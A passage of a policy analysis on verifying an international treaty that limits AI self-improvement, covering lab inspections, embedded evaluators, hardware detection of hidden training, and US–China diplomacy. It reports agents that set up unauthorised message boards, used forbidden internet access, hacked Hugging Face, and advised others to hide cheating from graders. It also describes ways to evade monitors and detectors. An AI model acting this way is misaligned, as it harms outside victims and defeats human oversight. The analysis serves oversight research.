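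Agents also change what they do when they expect their transcripts to be read. In July some agents warned newcomers not to look at answers that others had obtained by cheating, because the grader might find the answers in the newcomers' transcripts. Agents would have the same kind of reason to be careful if inspectors regularly read their chains of thought. Even honest reasoning is weak evidence of who directed case 2, because an agent's reasoning starts from its instructions, which another agent may have written.

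### What staff know

People can explain things that nobody wrote down. When METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, several mentioned that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which was outside the period METR was examining. An inspector who had only the July transcripts would not have known to ask for the earlier ones.

Interviews also suit case 2. An inspector can ask the director why she rejected the other four experiments, then ask a colleague the same question separately. If neither can answer without consulting an agent, the signature was probably a formality. In case 1, a similar conversation with the engineer would take ten minutes.

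But staff are unreliable witnesses to how much AI contributed. When METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May, it objected to the small sample and to the framing and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Under a treaty, staff would also be biased towards reporting human control, because an engineer whose project depends on it will tend to remember having been in control, perhaps sincerely.

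Inspectors' findings would also depend on which employees they may interview. METR says the private evidence in a 2025 review of Anthropic consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Key employees are the right people to ask about approvals, but the people who watched the agents every day may be more junior.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

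OpenAI had most of this evidence in July but still learned of the attack late. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, as Fortune reported, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first.

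OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it happened, partly by checking its evidence with the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

Agents left their first message for one another on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw some of this activity, along with internet access that the agents weren't supposed to have. The people who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. Somebody in the company had therefore seen part of the problem nearly eight weeks before anyone identified the whole of it. Inspectors who had asked the internal team in June about the agents' activity could have learned more than the security staff knew in July.

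ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face breach set off a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour by AI models, including the hacking of an Australian government website. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that there have been 80 incidents showing a loss of control, though some may be minor.

These were intrusions into other organisations, whose security staff could raise an alarm. An alteration to a successor model would have no outside victim to report it. The company looking for the July attackers had a strong interest in finding them and still took nine days with outside help, so a quiet change in a training recipe could well go undiscovered until after the successor had started work on the next model.

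Since then OpenAI has required automated monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must normally pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is unclear whether the monitors are good enough. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood employee reported finding a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system after attacking it for three weeks. METR had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

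### Evaluators who already work inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a laboratory with continuing access to its systems. Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement to accept independent assessments. By December each had started a programme.

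Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research as the company's first four assessors. Apollo's terms are the most clearly described, and the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

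| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, training data, training records and intermediate models, within agreed questions and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; OpenAI must join in before others discuss anything of substance |
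| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions and explains its limits; OpenAI can hold back supporting evidence |

The staff rules come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the second, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for judging who directed the research, because many research decisions take shape on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the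 list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture also matters more for a treaty than for a risk assessment. The next model's design is one of the main things people would have to choose under a rule on human direction, and an inspector who can't see the design can't check who chose it. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep the design secret, and a state would have a strategic one.

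None of the assessors is examining who directs the research as a whole. Apollo comes closest to case 4, since it wants to find out whether models try to subvert "their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR is looking for dangerous behaviour at OpenAI that the company's own tests may have missed, and examining whether the company's systems would recognise it. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos*, 2026). That would give outsiders a rare look at people making one of the decisions that a treaty might reserve for humans.

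Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, so they are less independent than the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, although Anthropic compares the two arrangements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with the company, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation work directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR separately asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Treaty inspectors would need at least this much independence, access and openness.

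Inspectors would also need time. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to find out whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A laboratory whose models build successors every few weeks could have a newer generation by the time the inspectors finished.

### Whose idea was it?

Under these generous assumptions, inspectors could use records to establish whether a named person approved a training run beforehand, what that person had received, which model generated the data for another, and which account started an experiment. A treaty would need little more than this for cases 1 and 3.

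Inspectors couldn't reliably tell whether an idea came from a person or an AI agent, and better records wouldn't help much. For example, an engineer might read an agent's weekly report and, two days later, propose a new way to train the next model. The report doesn't contain the proposal, but it mentions two of the results that the proposal combines. A complete archive would give inspectors the report, the proposal and the dates, but they couldn't determine from it whether she would have had the idea without the agent, and she may not know either. The reverse also happens, when an agent suggests an experiment that follows from a principle a person wrote into its instructions months before.

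Case 2 consists largely of exchanges like these, so a clause that depended on who had the idea would cause disputes even between an inspector and a laboratory that trusted each other. Inspectors could check compliance with a clause that required a named person to choose, before a specified step, from options the laboratory had recorded, including those that agents had discarded. A director who agreed to everything would formally comply with that clause, and the planted proposals would be one of the few ways to detect this.

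## Could one state check the line inside a rival state?

A government that suspects its rival of running the state-ordered loop in case 3 can't put six evaluators with staff laptops in the rival's laboratory. It would have to rely on what the rival agreed to show under the treaty and what it could find out without the rival's help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job in two. Inspectors must check that the state has told the truth about the computing it declares, and that it isn't hiding any more. The paper considers rules on models, data and code. For a rule on human direction, inspectors would also have to check what people did, and chips hold very little evidence of that.

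### What a rival can see without permission

A large data centre needs a building, a grid connection, cooling equipment and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A rival can photograph the building from orbit, estimate its power supply, and compare chip sales with the sites it knows about. If a country has bought far more chips than anyone can locate, the rival has reason to investigate, although resale, breakage and smuggling would leave some chips unaccounted for even in a country that complied with the treaty.

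Arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START let each side observe the other with its own satellites and forbid interference. An AI treaty could copy this provision, but satellites would reveal less. A missile silo has one use, while a data centre looks the same from above whether it is answering customers' questions or training a successor model. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a state can learn the broad outline of a rival's investment in computing and power this way. They doubt that even hacking and espionage could reliably reveal the details of what all the rival's chips are computing.

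Small sites are very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight H100s and their server draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. MIRI's draft agreement, on which he was first author, wouldn't require a state to declare one, since it exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s.

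A site that small couldn't run case 3 at an alarming speed, and testing which ideas also work in large models takes clusters that are harder to hide. Scher therefore suggests looking for cheating at the point where it requires those clusters. Inspectors who review the code of every large training run at declared sites might notice an unpublished method and ask where it came from. This works well under MIRI's draft, because there the new method is evidence of forbidden research. But under a treaty that permits AI research as long as people direct it, the state could answer that its own staff had directed the research that produced the method.

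*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. It finds that existing proposals focus on keeping controlled capacity from escaping control and deal less with finding capacity that was never controlled. Finding that capacity may matter more, since Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all. An escaped agent in case 5 would be about as hard to find as a small secret site, but the host government would want to help search for it.

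### People who might talk

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that other countries were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Intelligence services could look for similar gaps in AI research. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, few enough for a determined service to notice when a group of them changes employer and stops publishing.

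Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them rely on people and need little new technology: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC offers people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for informants and their families, and search warrants from an international judge the host country has agreed to.

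How well informants work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, as Baker and colleagues point out. This makes them less useful in case 3, the state-ordered loop. The Soviet germ-weapons programme had a huge staff, and insiders exposed it. A state-ordered loop would need electricians, cooling engineers and guards, who could describe the building but wouldn't know who was choosing the experiments. Perhaps a few dozen people would know that no human was choosing them. Scher makes the related point that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any experts. So informants would work best against programmes full of human researchers, which a rule on human direction would allow.

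### Telling training from inference

The other three layers use hardware at declared sites. Security features inside AI chips could log what the chips do. Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange. Sensors could measure physical quantities such as power.

Features inside the chip would reveal the most, but they are the hardest for rivals to trust. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so neither a Chinese nor an American inspector could be sure what the other country's chips were logging. New features would also take years to spread, because states would first have to replace the chips they own. Devices outside the chip could be simpler, and both sides could inspect them or build them together. Harack and colleagues think some might be ready after as little as several months of focused work.

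Since then, researchers have tried several ways to tell training from inference without looking at any code. These methods rely on the repeating physical pattern of training. Each training step runs data forward through the model, works backwards to calculate how the weights should change, and updates them. Inference has only the forward part. In a large training run, thousands of chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, and the site's power use drops each time.

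Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the work that wasn't training. They then spent five rounds trying to fool it, for example by mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Its accuracy averaged 95 percent on kinds of disguise it hadn't seen before, or 92 percent when they included attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier. On the hardest disguises, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent.

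All of this assumes that the chips' reports are accurate. A state that owns the machines could send inspectors readings from a permitted job while running a banned one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on the chip's own reports by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and taking 10 million readings a second. With five seconds of data, they could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy.

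Putting a probe on every chip would mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one power meter for the whole site would be enough. Training makes power use pulse once a second, but the pulse speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks clog, so they borrowed software that sonar operators and astronomers use to track faint signals whose frequency changes. The meter would need to take only two readings a second. A 1 percent false alarm rate per five-minute window would still produce about three false alarms a day at a site that follows the rules, so they added a second test that accumulates evidence over many windows.

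| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Training without disguise | Training in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine models of chip | 98.2 percent accuracy | 43 to 87 percent accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cables | 930 recordings of one chip, plus 680 of disguised training | 97 percent accuracy | Caught at least 99 percent of the time for three disguises, 48 to 88 percent for a fourth |
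| Kimpson and colleagues | One power meter for the site | Simulated data centres | At least 96 percent detected | 87 percent of the best-hidden runs caught within a day |

The fourth disguise Gargiulo and Kulp tested was to train a small add-on to the model in short bursts between long stretches of inference. When they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power as the weights update, detection rose to at least 98 percent.

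Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In Kimpson and colleagues' test on a very small model, the operator who hid best from the site meter had to use 93 percent more computing power to get the same result. They had no power data from a real data centre, and they say that a large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the pulse. Inspectors would then need another meter on the chips' side of the battery.

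These are good results for a treaty that bans training at certain sites. They help much less with a treaty that permits AI research, because a site where people and agents run experiments (case 2) trains models all day. The meter would detect the permitted runs, but inspectors would still have to find out how big each run was and whether any of them was training an undeclared successor. Total energy use puts only a loose limit on hidden computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the worst-case limit becomes about twenty times tighter if the verifier can make every extra check the paper considers, but no verifier can do that today. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training and inference may also come to look more alike, which would weaken all of these detectors.

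### Re-running a sample

Inspectors could also ask the state to prove what its chips did. For each workload, the state would keep the code, inputs and outputs, and give the inspectors only a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from its hash. The inspectors would then pick some workloads at random, receive the originals in a secure place, check them against the hashes, and run the work again. The state couldn't rewrite a record after learning that the inspectors had chosen it, because any change to the data would produce a different hash.

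Parts of this system exist on paper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records hashes of everything entering and leaving a data centre. It doesn't cover the traffic between chips inside, and it leaves the re-running to a separate facility. Two runs of the same job often differ slightly because AI chips round their numbers and do many sums at once, so a state could blame any mismatch on this noise, or hide messages in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes, however, that modern software gives identical results to the last digit as long as the inspector knows a list of key settings.

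Suppose that 1 percent of the workloads at declared sites are forbidden and inspectors draw 200 at random. The chance that they draw at least one forbidden workload is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. With 299 workloads it reaches 95 percent. The number barely depends on whether the state ran a hundred thousand workloads or a hundred million, which is why sampling is so attractive.

But the inspectors also have to recognise the forbidden workloads in their sample. If they recognise half of them, the chance of catching at least one falls to 63 percent, and if they recognise one in ten, it falls to 18 percent. They will also wrongly flag some innocent workloads. If they flag 3 percent of these, a sample of 200 would on average contain two forbidden workloads and produce six false accusations, and diplomats would have to defend every accusation, true or false.

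The state could also put all its forbidden computing into one enormous job among 100,000 small ones. That job might use 1 percent of the chips' time, yet a random sample of 200 jobs would include it only 0.2 percent of the time. Inspectors could prevent this by sampling random chips at random moments instead of random jobs. Neither method would find forbidden work that the state moved to an undeclared site, however large the sample.

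### Two agents on the same chips

The work that matters most to a self-improvement treaty would be the hardest to recognise. For example, two agents might run on the same model in the same data centre. One is finding out why a shop's website is slow. It reads the code, writes a test, runs it and compares the timings. The other does the same with the program that will train next year's model. The power meter, chip readings and network hashes would not distinguish the two jobs. Re-running both would confirm that the state had declared them accurately, but an inspector would have to read the text to see that only one was AI research.

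Scher considers using a classifier to check every prompt, tool call and answer for forbidden research. AI companies already screen their customers' requests for other banned uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers every chip would be much harder. Users could also disguise their requests, and since inference needs few chips, the state could run its research agents on a small cluster without the classifier. Hospitals, banks and ministries might object to a system, designed partly by a foreign government, that reads everything they ask an AI.

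Reading the text still wouldn't show who took the initiative. Inspectors can't reliably settle that even in a laboratory that wants to help them, and a state that wanted to mislead them could generate any number of instructions that sound human. One check in Baker and colleagues' scheme is that the declared models, data and code have the properties the treaty requires, but this wouldn't show who chose the code.

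*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions that states might want to prohibit AI research by AI systems that could trigger uncontrolled development, but leaves detecting such research to future work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing people instead of records. It argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and that a laboratory can't honour the Beijing red line that way. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, that work would stop until they could, and repeated failures would bring heavier penalties.

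Bodkin and colleagues designed this audit for use inside a company, but it could also help one state check another. It is much harder for a government to fake an hour of good answers from someone who has never understood the work than to forge a signature. A minister who had only approved case 3 would fail the audit. But an able engineer could learn over a weekend to explain a design that an agent had chosen. The audit would show that somebody understands the research, but a state could keep a few such people on hand without letting them decide anything.

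### Secrets and yes-or-no answers

The engineer's explanation would also be valuable to the auditor's own country, as would any log that could prove human direction. To show that a research director made a real choice, the inspected state would have to reveal the experiments she turned down, and a list of ideas that didn't work can save a competitor months. Anthropic doesn't show its model architecture even to evaluators it picked itself. Governments would be less open with a rival, particularly if the same machines also did military work.

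Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and inspect together, and whose contents neither side could read. The accused state would first hand over hashes of its workloads. Later it would send the originals to the neutral site in encrypted form, and the other state would send its tests, also in secret. Computers there would check the originals against the hashes, run the tests and release only the results, ideally a yes or a no. This relies on "confidential computing", a feature of some chips that hides data even from whoever operates the machine, or on new network devices that produce the hashes. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

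Even yes-or-no answers can leak a lot of information, since twenty well-chosen questions are enough to identify one possibility in a million. A test presented as a search for forbidden training data could actually check whether the model has a design feature that interests the other side's engineers. The accused state would want to read each test beforehand, but then it could prepare its models and records to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the machinery while keeping the content of the tests secret, and developing ways to check that a test does what its designers claim. They accept that such checks may never be perfect. They also want more work on whether confidential computing can withstand extremely sophisticated attacks, because an intelligence agency would have strong reasons to attack this building.

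The method suits some rules better than others. A program can check whether a training run exceeded 10^24 operations, whether a named person signed before it began, and whether the record lists the options that person rejected. Deciding whether people directed the research takes judgment, so in practice an AI model would have to read the logs, and both governments would have to trust that model. The logs would still come from the state under suspicion. If the neutral site returned a "no", the accuser would have no evidence to publish, and the accused could blame a software fault. Test-ban disputes are bitter even though everyone can read the seismic data.

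### How soon would any of this work?

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues rated how ready states were to verify several kinds of agreement. For rules on what data centres compute, they answered "No" if states tried to verify them at once and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss. Baker and colleagues reached a similar view that month. They thought whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could offer some assurance with little preparation, but determined states could probably get around the chip features and devices until engineers had solved a long list of problems. Engineers would need to build computing clusters that both sides trust, make enclosures that nobody can open unnoticed, and find ways to detect data designed to fool a re-run, among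 other things.

Tests in 2026 improved the prospects for telling training from inference, but none took place in a working data centre with thousands of chips. Five years of effort starting in July 2025 would end in mid-2030, more than two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Brakel has urged countries to invest more in hardware verification to make possible a deal that includes both China and the United States.

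Delay can undermine a treaty even after states sign it. Detection is useful only if it leaves time for a response, which in MIRI's draft by Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals who agree to pause frontier AI and monitor each other for cheating. The agreement can last while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to react. In Gan's example, cooperation holds for about 19 months. Matching safety research that both sides can verify extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. These figures depend on invented inputs and a model of a general pause, so they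 don't predict how long a self-improvement treaty would last. They do suggest that cheaper monitoring could help an agreement last much longer, and that a monitoring system which takes five years to build could arrive after the agreement had collapsed.

### What each wording would need

Capability and pace are somewhat easier to observe from abroad than human direction, at least for models on sale. A foreign government can buy access to a rival's product and test it without the rival's cooperation, and repeated tests would show roughly how fast the rival's models are improving. But the models that matter most may never go on sale. Scher also points out that governments can't test a model they don't know exists, that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

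| Wording | What an inspector must see | What can see it today | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Who approved each step, what they understood, and whether they could have refused | Informants and intelligence services, and interviews if the state allows them | An official signs whatever the agents propose |
| Capability | Every strong model, including unreleased ones, under tests that bring out its full ability | Tests of models on public sale | Keep the best model secret, or train it to do badly on the tests |
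| Acceleration | Dated scores for all internal models, and how much of the gain came from AI | Scores of released models, which show a rough pace but not its cause | Withhold the newest models and attribute any gain to more chips |
| Computation cap | Every sizeable group of chips, and the size of each training run | Satellite images, power supply and chip sales, for large sites only; meters have passed only small-scale and simulated tests | Use a small undeclared site, or split the work into runs below the limit |

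## What wording might the United States and China accept?

Any rule on self-improvement needs the agreement of both the United States and China, because American laboratories lead in automating AI research and Chinese ones are their closest rivals. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but neither government has accepted a limit on AI research. The two governments' public statements give some idea of what each would sign.

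### What Washington has offered

Trump opposes limits mainly because he thinks they would make the United States lose its lead. In Ireland in September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that he also called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

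The US president prefers promises that nobody can enforce, such as the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies agreed to outside assessments. On the same day, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term.

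American officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, including the software in weapons. Unless the official definition is much narrower, a treaty banning "superintelligence" would seem to ban all AI, so its drafters would need a different word.

Trump was a little more open to rules in November. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle SI". He also said the technology had "some bad elements", according to the same article. The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy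 trillions of dollars of value. He had also spoken of "standard guardrails" after the May summit, and Gizmodo found no specifics then either.

These remarks are consistent if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies and to rules that slow American companies, but not to a deal between two presidents that requires few concessions. His view may be less settled than that. If this reading is right, he might sign a short bilateral text that bans only what no American company wants to do.

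### What Beijing has said

Xi has used similar wording about human control of AI for months. In June he warned of a "loss of control", and in July he said countries must work together to keep AI under human control. He urged safeguards again at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

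That sentence is all Xi says about AI in the official Chinese record, a Xinhua report that People's Daily carried as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The record uses "super intelligence" only in Trump's remarks, where he lists it with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House had announced in September that both leaders agreed to use the new term. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing's foreign ministry said that month that it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to the term.

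Translation is another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In People's Daily, Xi warns of AI's "security risks", while the same sentence in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reads "safety risks". To an American researcher, AI safety mostly concerns models that misbehave, while a Chinese official may also be thinking of hackers and political stability. The two governments could promise to cooperate on *anquan* and mean different things by it.

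Four days before Trump mentioned joint guardrails, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

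Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, to mean a "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve I. J. Good's loop of machines designing better machines. Some may treat the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The article also does not call for slowing down. So a writer in an official journal can now express this fear, but that doesn't commit the government to any limit.

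Leia Wang, also of the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government sees calls to slow down AI as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. After Amodei urged democracies to keep their AI lead "as large as possible", China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI.

### The dialogue and the Shenzhen summit

After the May summit, the Chinese government announced that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm this. In September negotiators discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that later that month the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits and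 a channel for reporting incidents. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway".

The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear whether it did. In a speech shortly before the Shenzhen summit, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. The presidents discussed AI there, but they may have counted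 their own meeting as the promised round. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The most specific result of the summit concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview he described the promise as covering only "major" military operations. A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would violate the first version but not the second.

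VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appears in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, agreed with the principle but told VOA that the two sides need to define clearly which decisions must stay with people. Otherwise, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The same problem arises, with less urgency, when a research director chooses from a shortlist made by her AI agents.

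### The nuclear sentence of 2024

A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bill, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, treats this as a foundation for a wider dialogue on AI risks.

The agreement was a single sentence, which both governments published in their accounts of the meeting. The governments didn't define human control or arrange for anyone to check it. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, since it had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022.

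The two governments could write a similar sentence about research: "The two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the development of AI systems." Xi has said nearly that, and Trump might accept it because it sets no specific limit. But each government would decide for itself whether it was in control, so a government that ran case 3, the state-ordered loop with no human decisions, could still claim to comply.

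The nuclear sentence works without inspectors because neither government is tempted to break it. A sentence about AI research would work without inspectors only where that was also true.

### Who is afraid of losing control?

Khanna argues that both states fear losing control of AI and that China, as the more closed society, fears it more. Puel (2026) gives this some support, arguing in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. An AI agent that nobody controls would alarm any government with that priority.

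But the Party could keep political control of a project in which no person chose the experiments. Beijing might consider an automated research loop in a state laboratory, ordered by the leadership and watched by the security services, safer than a private company where thousands of engineers make their own choices. An American president could feel the same about a Department of Energy programme. Khanna's argument is therefore strong for rogue agents but weak for case 3.

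In Case 3, each state also has an incentive to exempt itself. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each government gets 3 if neither runs the loop and 1 if both do. If only one runs it, that government gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each government then does better by running the loop whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival runs it too.

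Now suppose they sign a ban, and a government that cheats has a probability q of being discovered early enough for its rival to start a loop too. Cheating is worth

5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 5 − 4q

which is below 3 only if q is more than one half. A declaration without inspections would leave q wherever spies and satellites happen to put it.

The result depends on how much each leader thinks winning is worth. A president who believes that "whoever wins SI wins", as Trump said again after the summit, might value running the loop alone at 20. His rival would then need to be able to catch him about nine times in ten to deter him. A leader who believed the warning in *Qiushi* might value running it alone at only 2, which is less than he gets if nobody runs it. He would hold back as long as he trusted the other side to do the same. So persuading leaders that the loop is dangerous could help a treaty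 as much as better instruments would.

### How a limit looks from behind

Amodei's plan for slowing down gives Beijing a reason to distrust any American proposal. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that they should maximize that lead to have "breathing room". A Chinese official could conclude that an American limit is meant to keep China behind. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said after the summit that the United States "must stay ahead".

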